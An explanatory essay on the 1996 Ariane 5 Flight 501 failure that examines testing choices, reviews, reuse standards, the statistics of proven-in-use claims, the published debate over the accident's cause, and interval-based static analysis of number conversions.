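- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6 milliseconds, which would complicate the electronics between them and might reduce precision further.

To see what the difference in timing involves, suppose the electronics simply repeated each simulated acceleration six times. On average, the unit would then receive each value about 3 milliseconds late. If the acceleration changed by 10 metres per second squared during the climb, the calculated velocity would be wrong by about:

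10 × 0.003 = 0.03 metres per second

An error of a few centimetres per second could matter to engineers checking how accurately the rocket would reach its orbit, but it would make almost no difference to whether BH overflowed. If BH had grown linearly, it would have been about a third above its limit when the alignment window was due to close, so a simulation would have had to understate it by about a quarter to miss the overflow. If BH grew faster than linearly, an even less accurate simulation could still have found the fault.

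Lions and colleagues judged the four arguments "technically valid" but saw a definite risk in assuming that qualification on its own, or previous use on Ariane 4, had validated such critical equipment. A system test should also show that the whole system works in its particular application, and they preferred to accept lower accuracy in the test to achieve this. Engineers could demonstrate the precision of the guidance separately, by analysis and computer simulation.

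The Board seems right, and perhaps too lenient on the first argument, since the equipment tests had not covered the flight. Precision and failure modes are good reasons to have a model of the unit, but the project could have run most simulations with the model and a few with a real unit. One run of the planned trajectory that included the countdown would probably have been enough.

Eachus gave a different reason for the decision, that the test rig had become too expensive and was behind schedule. This is plausible, but neither cost nor schedule is among the reasons in the Board's report. He also wrote that the project reused the software "without testing", which is an overstatement because the units did go through equipment tests.

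A third option, running the unit's own software in a simulation, would have avoided most of the hardware problems. Lions and colleagues noted that the system simulations had used only the simulated output of the unit, not a detailed simulation of it. After the accident, engineers completed a simulation that ran the unit's software and reproduced the shutdowns, less than seven weeks after the launch. Such a test needs no turntable or test connector. The software also does not have to run in real time, so the mismatch between 1 and 6 milliseconds would have been easier to handle.

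### Reviews and the missing statement of limits

The Board regarded reviews as the most important protection against failures. The Ariane 5 reviews took place at every level, involved all the major partners and outside experts, and dealt with thousands of problems. The Board accepted that a software design error like this one is hard to find, but it still called the review process a contributory factor. The reviewers had missed both the limits of the alignment software and the fact that the tests were too narrow to reveal them.

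Reviews often compare one document with another, such as a design with its specification or test results with a test plan. Here the documents could agree perfectly because Ariane 5's trajectory was missing from the specification, and so from the tests engineers derived from it. A reviewer would have had to notice that the trajectory was missing from all of them.

Lions and colleagues thought a declaration of limits would have helped. The unit's specification did not list the operational restrictions that resulted from the way the supplier had built it. The Board wanted such a list to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and believed it would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. An entry for BH might have read:

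*Horizontal speed must stay below V until 50 seconds after the start of flight mode. Above V, the unit will shut down.*

Anyone with the trajectory could have compared the rocket's horizontal speed at H0 plus 47 seconds with V, without understanding the alignment function or reading any Ada.

However, the partners had already concluded that BH was safe. If the supplier had listed only the limits it thought a rocket might reach, it could well have left out the limit on BH. The rule would therefore need to cover every limit in the software, even those a rocket seems unlikely to reach. For number conversions, the list would have been short, because the project's analysis had found only seven variables that could overflow.

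A list of the unit's restrictions would have helped only if someone who knew the trajectory had read it. The Board recommended a separate software qualification review for each device that contains software, with the Industrial Architect (Aerospatiale) taking part and every restriction on use made explicit. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. Either recommendation might have been enough, but together they would have shown the same people both the unit's limits and the rocket's needs.

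### How much the Ariane 4 record could show

The project's other reason for trusting the unit was its service on Ariane 4. Engineers use the term "proven in use" for the argument that a component is sound because it has worked in service. Stating this argument statistically shows how strong it is and what it assumes.

Suppose a unit has flown 60 times without a failure, which is close to the 57 launches that Furniss counted. If the chance of failure on each flight is p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

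(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the unit failed on more than about 5% of flights, a record this good would occur less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of flights gives nearly the same failure rate.

| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate per flight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 113 (Ariane 4's successful launches over its whole career) | 2.6% |
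| 200 | 1.5% |

This is weak evidence for a launcher with a reliability goal of 98.5%, which allowed the whole rocket to fail on 1.5% of flights. It would take about 200 flights without a failure to show, at this level of confidence, that the inertial unit alone failed no more often than that. Carrying two units on each flight would not double the evidence about their shared software. The engineers also had evidence from tests and analysis, so they could reasonably have believed that the true failure rate was far below 5%.

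The calculation also assumes that future flights are of the same kind as past ones. Let q be the share of new flights that stay within the conditions of the old ones. The record provides no evidence about the rest, where the chance of failure could be anything up to 100%. The upper bound for the new use is therefore:

0.05q + (1 − q)

If q, the share of new flights that resemble the old ones, is 90%, the upper bound on the probability of failure rises from 5% to 14.5%. But every normal Ariane 5 flight would go outside Ariane 4's range of horizontal speed while the alignment function was running. For that function q was zero, so the bound was 100% however many Ariane 4 flights had succeeded.

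The unit's service history on Ariane 4 was still useful evidence for its other parts. The gyroscopes, the databus connection and the attitude calculation did similar work on both rockets, and nothing suggests that they were at fault on Flight 501. To use that history fairly, engineers would therefore need to check which inputs had changed for each function.

In a handbook on software reuse, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2011), which writes the standards for European space projects, described service history as equivalent to testing in which nobody has controlled the choice of test runs. Ariane 4 launches gave the alignment software a narrow set of test runs. BH stayed well within its limit in all of them, so the launches had never tested what happened beyond it. ECSS also warned that service history can be worth less than it first appears, because previous use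 is difficult to compare with intended use, and reuse often involves changes that only seem small.

This problem also affects hardware and occurs outside Europe. The Aerospace Corporation's *TOR-2009(8546)-8604*, an American report on reusing space hardware and software, notes that investigators often attribute mission failures to wrong assumptions about whether older items suit a new use.

### What current rules require of reused software

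IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets the strictest conditions for a proven-in-use claim. A supplement on reused software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), allows the claim only for the lower two of the standard's four safety levels. The supplier must document the combinations of inputs, execution sequences and timing that will occur in the new use. These combinations must have occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency. The hardware and the pattern of demands on the software must also be identical.

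Requiring the same frequency makes sense statistically because the 5% bound assumes that past and future uses are of the same kind. The supplement also counts as input any data that the hardware generates internally. It warns that a claim may be difficult to support when the inputs are analogue, as the accelerometer signals in the Ariane unit were. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the standard's requirements "very demanding" and leaves overall responsibility with the end user, even if a supplier carries out the assessment.

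The Ariane unit would have failed this test. To make the claim, somebody would have had to document the inputs on an Ariane 5 flight, including the missing trajectory, and those inputs had never occurred on Ariane 4. But the rule is so strict that almost any component moved to a new rocket would fail it, including the many that would work well. Software that fails is not necessarily unsafe, but the project must justify it by one of the standard's two other routes.

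EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts the civil aircraft standard DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software meets its rules (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*). The *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide to what changed from the previous version, explains that credit for service history depends on its amount, its relevance and the problems that occurred. The applicant has to define how it will use the history, have the safety assessment process examine it and submit it to the authority. The FAA considered the revised rules difficult enough to recommend bringing in technical specialists.

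The relevance requirement could have exposed the Ariane problem if the applicant or the authority had compared the two trajectories. A separate rule that developers must evaluate unresolved problem reports when they reuse software would not have helped, because BH had never caused a problem on Ariane 4. The December 1992 version of DO-178 already had a section on moving software to a different aircraft. That same year, the Ariane project decided to leave the real units out of its simulations.

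The most relevant rules today are those of ECSS, whose software standard covers launchers. Under the current version, ECSS (2025), a project must assess existing software against its functional, performance and quality requirements. It records the results and the assumptions behind them in a reuse file, which it gives to the customer. If the operating environment of critical software changes, the project must also analyse whether the software needs more verification and validation. If development records are missing and the project cannot reconstruct them, it can use service history, but must consider how relevant that history is to the new environment.

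Assessing the unit against its requirements might have found nothing on Ariane 5, because the partners had left the trajectory out of them. The gap analysis in the ECSS handbook has the same weakness, since it compares the requirements for the old software with those of the new project. The rule about a changed environment would have worked better, because a new rocket with a different trajectory is a changed environment even if the requirements omit it. But the project could have complied on paper by stating that it had considered the change and the margin was large, which is essentially what it concluded about BH.

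The handbook also advises projects to analyse every function of the existing software, including those they do not need. It recommends new requirements to prevent harm from unneeded functions, and lists data conversion and range checking among the matters that may need their own requirements. A project that followed this advice carefully would have had two chances to find the BH conversion, as part of an unneeded function and as a conversion with a limited range.

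Under another ECSS rule, if software components share resources and a failure in a less critical one can spread to a more critical one, the project has to put both in the higher category. After lift-off, the alignment function could stop the processor that calculated the rocket's attitude, so it would have needed the same care as the attitude calculation. The suggested measures for critical software include isolating failures, consistency checks, and tests that execute every branch of the code. Branch tests alone would not have found the overflow, because a conversion with no guard has no branch for large values, and a test with a small BH would have run the line successfully.

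Of the three sets of rules, IEC's would have been the most certain to stop the reuse of the unit based on its record, because they require a project to list the new inputs. The ECSS rules would probably have led a careful team to find the problem, and they are more practical for rockets because each design flies differently. But they depend on someone comparing the old and new conditions numerically.

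## The dispute over the cause

Few people have challenged the Board's account of what happened on Flight 501, but engineers and computer scientists who accepted it argued for years about what had caused the loss. Different people blamed the code, the specification, the systems engineering, the missing tests or the programming language. Some of these disagreements are about facts, or about what would have happened if the project had acted differently. Others come from different meanings of "cause" and "software error".

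### Which conditions the loss depended on

One test for a cause is whether the accident would still have happened without it. Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, wrote in *The Ariane 5 Accident* (1998) that accidents usually have many such causes and that the US Air Force defines "cause" this way. Dewar, an advocate of Ada, made the same point about Flight 501 in a newsgroup discussion. The table applies the test to the main conditions.

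| Condition on Flight 501 | Would the flight have survived without it? |
|---|---|
| The alignment function kept running after lift-off | Almost certainly |
| The BH conversion had no protection | Probably, unless another variable overflowed |
| Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 | Almost certainly |
| Any exception shut down the inertial unit | Probably |
| Both units ran the same software | Possibly, if the second program had handled BH differently |
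| The unit's specification left out the Ariane 5 trajectory | Probably, if the supplier had used it to check BH |
| Nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight | Almost certainly, since the test would have exposed the fault |
| The on-board computer used diagnostic data as flight data | Almost certainly not |

The diagnostic data made the nozzles swing, so it was a cause of the break-up 39 seconds after H0. But with no working inertial unit, the rocket would have been lost a little later anyway. Whether the data counts as a cause therefore depends on whether one is explaining the break-up or the loss of the mission.

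The test also does not rank the conditions. The loss depended on Ariane 5's faster climb, but nobody regards a new rocket's trajectory as a mistake. To call one condition "the cause", a writer needs another criterion, such as which came earliest, who was responsible for it, or which would be most useful to change on future projects. The parties to the dispute used different criteria, mostly without saying so.

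### Errors in the inertial unit's software

Lions and colleagues attributed the failure to a complete loss of guidance and attitude information, caused by "specification and design errors" in the inertial unit's software. They also faulted the programme's analysis and testing. Elsewhere they called the overflow and the lack of protection against it the "primary technical causes", and the review process a "contributory factor".

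There is a good case for this wording. The hardware in both units was working, so a breakdown could not explain the loss. Different software in the same units would have saved the flight without any change to the rocket or its trajectory. The wording covers both the specification and the code, so it does not blame programmers alone.

Le Lann read the Board's report more narrowly, writing that the Board had found poor software engineering practice to be "the culprit". That is harsher than what the Board wrote. It found that the supplier had followed the specification it was given and that several partners had agreed to leave BH unprotected. It also wanted tests of the complete system. But its formal statement of the cause puts the errors "in the software" and does not mention the agreement to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification, so Le Lann's reading is understandable.

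### Errors in the system around the software

Le Lann argued that the real causes were faults in system engineering, the work of turning a customer's requirements into a complete specification of a computing system and its parts. Software engineers then build the software parts. In his view, the inertial unit's programmers had done their job correctly, because their program matched the incomplete specification they received.

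He listed ten faults: three in capturing requirements, five in system design and two in dimensioning (choosing sizes and quantities). Several concern redundancy. The two most directly related to the overflow are that nobody had specified when the alignment task should stop, and that nobody had asked a flight engineer for the possible range of horizontal velocity.

Le Lann argued that a programmer can work out the range of a purely internal variable, such as a counter, from the code, but that the range of BH depends on how fast the rocket moves, which no programmer can find there. He concluded that giving BH too little room was a dimensioning fault, and that calling it a software design error was as wrong as using that label for the choice of too slow a processor.

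To support this, Le Lann argued that if engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same limited space for the result, Flight 501 would still have failed, and the Board would have called it a hardware design error. He thought both labels equally meaningless.

The thought experiment shows that the same mistake could occur in hardware, but not that the mistake on Flight 501 was outside the software. If an architect gives a carpenter too small a height for a door, the fault is in the door, but the architect is responsible for it. Le Lann was mostly writing about who was responsible, while the Board was mostly describing where the errors were.

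Le Lann seems largely right about responsibility. A supplier without the trajectory could not have calculated BH for Ariane 5. But engineers had analysed every conversion and identified BH as a risk, so they could have asked for its largest value in flight. Le Lann accepted in his later note that a good software engineering method might "with luck" have led someone to ask about the range of horizontal velocity.

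In that note he also argued that the failure had a single cause: nobody had specified that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. In his view, only an engineer who knew Ariane 5's technology could have done so. He therefore described Flight 501 as the only flight of a fictitious "Ariane 4.5", a launcher halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5.

This argument assumes that Ariane 4 needed alignment after lift-off. Lions and colleagues wrote that the function serves no purpose once a launcher has lifted off, and questioned running it in flight even where the countdown requirement was still valid. It ran in flight on Ariane 4 only because the 50-second window was fixed. The missing instruction to stop at lift-off was therefore already a fault on Ariane 4. It was a fault in the requirements, as Le Lann said, but an Ariane 4 engineer could have noticed it without knowing anything about Ariane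 5.

### Whether BH steered the nozzles

Le Lann stated as fact that the inertial unit sent BH to the on-board computer and that BH determined the nozzle commands. If so, the rocket would have needed a correct BH to fly, and the overflow would have damaged the steering even if the unit had kept working.

The Board's account contradicts this. Lions and colleagues described BH as an internal result of the alignment function and attributed the nozzle movements to the diagnostic data that the unit sent after declaring a failure.

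The timing on Ariane 4 supports the same conclusion. Alignment stopped 41 seconds after H0 on a normal launch, with most of the climb still ahead, so the rocket could not have kept steering by a number that its software no longer calculated.

Le Lann's claim also conflicts with the rest of his argument. He held that the alignment task was useless after lift-off on Ariane 5 and that the system should have stopped it. If BH had determined the nozzle commands, stopping the task would have removed a steering input.

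He may have been partly right about where BH went. Garlington and O'Halloran both linked the 16-bit format to a databus, so the unit could have sent BH to other equipment that did not use it for steering. Le Lann based his analysis on the Board's report, which does not mention such a message.

The mistake does not affect Le Lann's argument about dimensioning, because the range of BH depended on horizontal velocity whether or not anything used the result.

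### An unwritten precondition

Jean-Marc Jézéquel, of the French research institute IRISA, and Bertrand Meyer, whose company sold the programming language Eiffel, gave a different diagnosis. In *Design by Contract* (1997), a version of their article *Put it in the contract*, they called the failure a "reuse specification error" because the project had reused a module without any precise statement of the conditions it needed.

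In design by contract, programmers attach such statements to each piece of software. A precondition must be true when another part of the program calls a routine, and a postcondition must be true when the routine finishes. An invariant is a property that operations have to preserve. Eiffel has all three built in, and the proposed precondition for the BH conversion was a single comparison:

```eiffel
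require
   horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

Jézéquel and Meyer blamed reuse after ruling out other causes. They saw no sign of incompetence or bad management. They did not fault the language, because Ada could have caught the exception. In their view, the analysis that found BH needed no protection was right for Ariane 4, and engineers need not check for a condition they have proved cannot occur. More testing might have helped, but no project can test everything.

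"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" concludes that a contract would probably have prevented the crash. A compiler option can turn contracts into automatic checks during testing. The checks can also stay on in flight, although the paper says limits on processor time would probably have ruled this out. Most importantly, tools can extract the contracts from the code as documentation, and a competent quality assurance team would have compared every call with its precondition.

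The best argument for their view is the Board's finding that the reason for trusting BH was missing from the source code. A contract would have put the assumption next to the line that depended on it. Tom DeMarco, a well-known writer on software projects, wrote to the magazine that contracts "almost certainly" would have caught the problem and that almost no other defence was likely to.

DeMarco's second claim is wrong, because the Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure. Jézéquel and Meyer's argument also has a gap where it relies on proof. The conclusion about BH was correct for Ariane 4, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to reach it. The engineers had skipped a check for a condition they believed was impossible but had apparently not proved to be so.

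Jézéquel and Meyer expected reviewers to see that the Ariane 5 software calling the routine did not meet its precondition. But the conversion was part of the alignment function, so the caller was probably inside the reused unit and the same on both rockets. Reviewers would have had to trace the limit from the 16-bit integer to BH, from BH to horizontal speed, and from speed to the Ariane 5 trajectory. A contract for the whole unit, stating the highest horizontal speed it could accept during alignment, would have been much easier to check against that trajectory. It would have been almost the same as the declaration of limits that the Board recommended.

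Leaving the precondition checks on in flight would not have helped by itself, because a violated precondition raises an exception and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception.

### Whether a contract would have been enough

Garlington replied, drawing on his work on flight controls for aircraft such as the F-16 and F-22. He had already found that the proposed precondition used the wrong number format and lacked a lower limit. More broadly, he argued that the documentation would work only if someone wrote the correct condition into the code and reviewers with the right expertise read the code, examined this condition thoroughly among many others, and had the information to judge it.

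A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeeded would be:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

For the contract to "probably" prevent the crash, each step would need a chance of success of about 87% or better. These numbers are only illustrative, and the steps are not independent, because a project careful enough to write this contract would also be more likely to have reviewers who read it. The true chance of preventing the crash would therefore be higher than calculated.

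The weakest step was getting reviewers the information they needed. The partners had deliberately left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier's reviewers could not have worked out the largest BH. Reviewers from the prime contractor could have obtained the trajectory, but their company had taken part in the decision to omit it. Garlington noted that the reviewer might even have been the engineer who left it out.

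This objection is much stronger than the errors in the precondition. Jézéquel and Meyer could have corrected their example with a small edit, and even a flawed limit might have made a reviewer ask how large BH would become, but the reviewer would have needed the trajectory to answer.

Garlington also argued that checking contracts at run time has drawbacks. If engineers test with the checks on and fly with them off, they fly a program they have not tested. The timing is different, which can hide faults in real-time software, and he had documented Ada compilers that produced wrong machine code when exceptions were suppressed. Testing both versions takes time away from other tests. Nick Leaton, who defended Eiffel in the discussion, answered that switching its checks off was trivial for a compiler and very unlikely to go wrong. Garlington's concern is reasonable for flight software, but it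 applies only to contracts checked at run time, not to those used only as documentation.

His alternative was an integrated test, which the Board's report suggested would have exposed the problem even with unchanged code and no reviews. Both remedies needed the trajectory, and both required the project to reverse an earlier decision. A test does not depend on anyone suspecting BH. If engineers simulate the planned flight with the real unit, the unit shuts down and they can look for the reason. A contract helps only if someone writes down the limit and someone else compares it with the new conditions, but it covers every trajectory, including those nobody has simulated.

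### What Jézéquel and Meyer said they had claimed

Jézéquel replied on a web page of comments that Garlington had criticised claims the article did not make. He wrote that the article was less than two pages long and meant only to interest readers in contracts for reusable software. He said contracts were not strictly necessary, and were not sufficient because they have to be part of a proper engineering process. He considered it necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context, and called the failure to do this on Ariane 5 the "primary cause".

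He also argued that contracts logically belong to a component's specification, even though programmers write them in the code. Tools can produce a document from the code, which partly answers Garlington's point that senior system engineers prefer documents to source code but does not answer his point about the trajectory.

Meyer conceded less. He still thought that systematic use of contracts would probably have prevented the crash, although nobody could prove it. He also thought that the alternatives were more difficult and costly. In a newsgroup post of 15 August 1997, he denied having presented contracts as the only method that could have found the flaw. Once someone has discovered a bug, he wrote, one can usually think of many methods that could have caught it. He maintained that reuse without a contract was the "direct cause" of the failure.

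Garlington had challenged the claims that contracts would have been sufficient to save the flight and that they were necessary. Jézéquel was right that the article did not say they were necessary. But the misreading was easy to make, because Jézéquel and Meyer had written that effective reuse requires design by contract and that reusing software without "Eiffel-like assertions" invites disaster. Garlington's challenge on sufficiency was fair, because the article had answered "probably yes" to whether contracts would have saved the flight.

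The evidence supports "possibly" better than "probably". Wes Groleau, a software engineer in the discussion, proposed "might have" for the same reason. Dewar agreed that clear interfaces were valuable but found the claim about Eiffel unjustified. Robert White, who worked on embedded systems, wrote that the aerospace industry had long passed requirements down through specifications, reviews and qualification tests. He thought the crash happened because the project had not fully followed this practice.

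The discussion also produced some evidence that the choice of language can matter. Ted Velkoff described writing about 4,000 lines each of Ada and C++ with contracts added by hand, as comments and as checks. This worked well for him, but he had to keep the comments and the code consistent himself, and he guessed that only about 20% of programmers would make the effort. In Eiffel the tools did most of this work. Velkoff's project was not flight software, but the Board found a similar difficulty on Ariane, where the code and its justifications no longer matched.

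### Requirements, the language and a causal graph

Ladkin judged Jézéquel and Meyer's argument "fundamentally mistaken" and Garlington's critique broadly correct. He still came closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's conclusion, but for a different reason.

He divided any system into requirements, design (including the program) and hardware. Everyone agreed that the Ariane hardware was not at fault. Jézéquel and Meyer had ruled out an error in design or implementation, so they should have concluded that the error was in the requirements. Instead they called it a reuse error and proposed a remedy in the program, which is part of the design.

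In Ladkin's own account, the programmers had written the software for Ariane 4's requirements. The range of BH depended on those requirements, but nobody had carried the limit over into the requirements for Ariane 5, where it conflicted with how the rocket flew. He saw a better requirements process, supported by integrated testing, as the natural remedy. Another programming language might have helped, but he did not consider it the most important factor.

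This argument is clear, but it treats the two kinds of error as alternatives, and the Board found both. The requirements omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory, and the designers left a conversion unprotected without checking its range. That was a design error even on Ariane 4, where it did no harm.

Ladkin still thought the language was partly to blame. Garlington had argued that Ada offered protection and that the team had deliberately not used it. Ladkin replied that a programmer can write any check in machine language too, but nobody would say that machine language encourages safe programming. He wanted a language that would make programmers write "No Handler" wherever they left an exception unhandled, so that safety examiners could find and question each case.

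On Flight 501, the rule would have marked the three unprotected variables in the code, giving outside reviewers useful information they lacked, but the engineers already knew about all three. An examiner would also have needed the trajectory to challenge the judgement about BH, and Ladkin accepted that inspectors can overlook an explicit warning. The language probably deserves a small share of the blame.

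He thought the objective way to settle such questions was a formal method developed by his group, Why-Because Analysis, which sets out the events and conditions of an accident in a graph and uses logic to check the links between them. According to the group's web page on the accident, Karsten Loer prepared the graph of Flight 501 from the Board's report. The graph contains about 30 events and conditions. It starts from the self-destruct command and goes back through the break-up and the nozzle movements to the on-board computer. There it splits into two branches, one for why the computer detected an imaginary deviation in the rocket's path and one for why it could not switch to the backup.

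In the graph, the unprotected conversion itself results from the use of Ariane 4 software, expectations based on Ariane 4 experience, and the fact that protection was unnecessary on Ariane 4. Other branches end in the specifications of the inertial unit and the on-board computer, the difference between the two rockets' trajectories, the Ariane 4 requirement for alignment, and insufficient testing with Ariane 5 data.

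On its page, the group calls Le Lann's argument "compelling" and says the graph supports it. The graph does support his general claim, since the programming decision has earlier causes, several of them specifications. But it does not support his later claim of a single root cause, because it has several end points and none of them leads to all the others.

The graph also depends on where its maker stopped tracing causes. It has no separate entry for the agreement to leave the trajectory out of the specification, and it lists insufficient testing as a cause of the failure to disable alignment, although the missing tests also explain why nobody discovered the overflow. Logic can be used to check whether the listed factors are enough to explain the accident, but not to decide which of them a project should have fixed.

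### What counts as a software error

Several writers used similar terms for different things. Ladkin criticised Robert Baber, who had written about the mathematics of the conversion, for calling inattention to preconditions the "direct cause". Accident investigators normally use that term for the last step before the accident, here the faulty guidance computation.

| Writer | Term | What the writer meant |
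|---|---|---|
| Lions and colleagues | Primary technical causes | The overflow and the missing protection |
| Le Lann | Unique cause | The missing requirement about when alignment should stop |
| Meyer | Direct cause | Reuse without a contract |
| Jézéquel | Primary cause | Reuse without checking the specification |
| Baber | Direct cause | Inattention to the conversion's precondition |
| Ladkin | Direct cause | The faulty guidance computation |

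"Software error" has at least three meanings in the dispute. If it means a fault located in software, Flight 501 was lost to a software error, because different code would have saved it. If it means that a program departs from its specification, the loss was mostly not a software error, since the unit continued alignment and shut down as specified. If it means a mistake by software engineers, the loss was only partly a software error, because partners at several levels approved the decision about BH. Much of Le Lann's disagreement with the Board disappears once these meanings are separated.

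In *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?*, Nuseibeh (1997) observed that explanations of the failure varied with the profession of the person giving them. Programmers blamed the unhandled exception, designers the shutdown rule, requirements engineers the unneeded alignment code, test engineers the missing tests, and project managers the reviews and the development process. He thought all of these explanations were valid, and noted that they came from researchers and that practitioners were much less keen to accept blame. He also blamed poor risk management, because the decision to leave BH unprotected was correct when the project made it and became wrong when the rocket changed, but nobody reviewed it. This fits the facts well, although "correct" may be generous, since nobody seems to have checked the decision against a trajectory.

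Despite their arguments, nearly everyone accepted that the project had relied on an assumption that held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5, and that someone should have compared the unit's limits with Ariane 5's flight profile. Condic, a software engineer, thought that on Ariane 4 a value so far outside the flight profile would most likely have meant a bad sensor, so switching to the other unit made sense. He thought the basic error was assuming, without testing, that the software was also fit for Ariane 5, and that no programming language or method could guard against this.

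Other disagreements do not depend on definitions. The Board's account settles the factual question of whether BH steered the nozzles. Whether a contract would probably have saved the flight depends on how the project's reviewers would have behaved, which nobody can establish now. Le Lann and the Board also differed over remedies. He wanted engineers to prove the system's design correct before building it, and doubted that simulation could ever give enough confidence. He may be right about rare faults, but the planned trajectory was enough to trigger the failure on Flight 501, so a single realistic simulation would probably have found it.

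### "A simple overflow"

The most common summary of the case is that a simple overflow destroyed the rocket. Hamilton traced one version to a university web page by the mathematician Douglas Arnold, which called the explosion "ultimately the consequence of a simple overflow". Hamilton pointed out that the Board had made no such finding.

The loss did depend on the overflow, as the summary says. If BH had fitted into the integer, both units would have kept working. But Lions and colleagues wrote that the source of the error "in itself did not cause the mission to fail", and they named the rule for handling exceptions as another contributor. The same overflow would probably have been harmless if the unit had ignored it, substituted the largest possible value or stopped only the alignment function. The word "ultimately" is also wrong, because the overflow had earlier causes in the requirements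 and the reuse of the unit.

The arithmetic behind the overflow was simple, but the reasons nobody prevented it were not. Engineers had identified the conversion as a risk and then dismissed it, so a programmer who learned only to beware of 16-bit integers would miss the main problem.

Hamilton overcorrected. He wrote that "there was no bug" and that the software did what its designers had agreed it should do. The second claim is mostly true, but the Board called the failure a "systematic software design error" and found the reasoning about BH faulty. Hamilton also wrote that BH was far outside the range the software was required to accept. The Board's public report gives no such range, and the specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, from which engineers could have derived one.

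An overflow in a function the rocket no longer needed shut down both inertial units, because both ran the same software and were required to stop after any exception. Nobody had tested that software on an Ariane 5 trajectory.

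## Repairing the launcher and checking the range of every number

Lions and colleagues made 14 recommendations and wanted the project to act on most of them before the next Ariane 5 flight. One of them, switching off the alignment function at lift-off, was enough to prevent the same overflow. They intended most of the others to expose similar undiscovered faults. One of these was to check the range of every variable in the flight software, which is hard to do reliably by hand. Researchers at INRIA developed a program that could do much of this checking automatically.

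### The fourteen recommendations

| Guards against | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Unneeded functions | R1: switch off alignment at lift-off, and run nothing in flight that the flight does not need |
| Untested conditions | R2: build a test facility with as much real equipment as possible, and run complete closed-loop simulations before every mission. R10: put trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. R11: review the test coverage of existing equipment |
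| Exceptions that stop a unit | R3: let no sensor stop sending best-effort data. R6: confine exceptions to single tasks and devise backups. R8: consider software failures when deciding which components are critical |
| Hidden assumptions | R5: review all flight software, identify its implicit assumptions and verify the range of its variables. R9: bring in outside reviewers, and have reviews examine the substance of arguments. R12: give justification documents the same attention as code |
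| Unclear responsibility | R4: hold a software qualification review for each device, with the Industrial Architect taking part. R13: set up a team to write the procedure for qualifying software. R14: organise the partners' cooperation more transparently |
| Slow investigations | R7: transmit more data when a component fails |

The Board did not group its recommendations, and several would fit in more than one row. R7 addresses a problem the investigators had faced when they had to recover hardware from a swamp to learn why the active unit had stopped, but it would not prevent an accident. In R14, the Board asked for "clear cut authority and responsibility" between partners. Several partners had jointly agreed to leave BH unprotected, so probably no single company felt obliged to defend the decision.

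ESA promised to act on all 14 recommendations, and its *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* reprinted the list. The evidence that the work was finished is more uneven. Engineers did stop the alignment function at lift-off for the second flight, as R1 asked. *A Bug and a Crash*, written while the project team still hoped to fly the following spring, reported that a newly appointed "software architect" would oversee more intensive and realistic ground simulation. If carried out, this plan would have partly met R14 and R2. For the range check, which is part of R5, there is a technical record of the tool and its later use.

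### From INRIA's research tool to PolySpace

Alain Deutsch and colleagues at INRIA developed the tool, called IABC, which later became the commercial product PolySpace. Accounts differ on whether its development began before or after the Ariane accident. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), an INRIA team was commissioned after the explosion to design an analyser that could detect such bugs. Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues (2009), in *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation*, dated IABC to around 1993 and wrote that its developers later scaled it up for Ariane 5's Ada programs. Both accounts can be right if the commission was to adapt an existing research tool.

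IABC is a static analyser, meaning it examines a program without running it. A test shows what a program does with one set of inputs. IABC covers all permitted inputs at once by using abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s. It replaces the exact value of each variable with a less detailed description that is certain to include every value the variable can take. The simplest description is an interval, defined by a lowest and a highest value.

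Checking a number conversion with intervals takes five steps:

1. An engineer states an interval for each input, such as a sensor reading.
2. The analyser goes through the program and does each calculation on intervals. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then x + y lies in [a + c, b + d]. Multiplying x by a positive constant k gives [ka, kb].
3. Where two branches of the program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers the results of both.
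4. In a loop, it repeats the calculation until the intervals stop growing. If they keep growing, it jumps to a much larger bound, if necessary infinity, so that the analysis ends.
5. At each conversion, it compares the interval with the limits of the target format. If the interval fits, no run of the program can overflow there as long as the inputs stay within their stated ranges. Otherwise the analyser raises an alarm.

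An analyser would raise no alarm at a protected conversion like the one reconstructed earlier, because the guard narrows the interval to the integer range before the conversion.

### The same program with two rockets' velocities

*Introduction*, a set of lecture slides on abstract interpretation (Miné, 2012), reproduces the one-line Ada statement that failed on Flight 501. The statement first multiplies BH by a scale factor, which is 1 divided by a constant with "LSB" in its name. LSB usually stands for "least significant bit", so the constant is probably the amount of BH that one integer step represents. The statement then converts the result to a 16-bit signed integer without a check first. Finally, it seems to repackage the same 16 bits as an unsigned number, which would suit a value being sent to a databus or a memory record.

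A simplified version with invented numbers shows how an analyser would treat this conversion. Suppose the software adds up horizontal acceleration, a, once a second during 40 seconds of flight:

v = v + a × 1 second

It then multiplies the velocity, v, by 1,000 and converts it to a 16-bit integer. The largest velocity that fits is 32.767 metres per second.

Suppose an engineer states that Ariane 4's horizontal acceleration always lies between −0.25 and 0.25 metres per second squared. Then v lies in [−0.25, 0.25] after one second, [−0.5, 0.5] after two seconds and [−10, 10] after 40 seconds. The scaled value lies in [−10,000, 10,000], so the analyser has proved the conversion safe for every flight that keeps to those accelerations.

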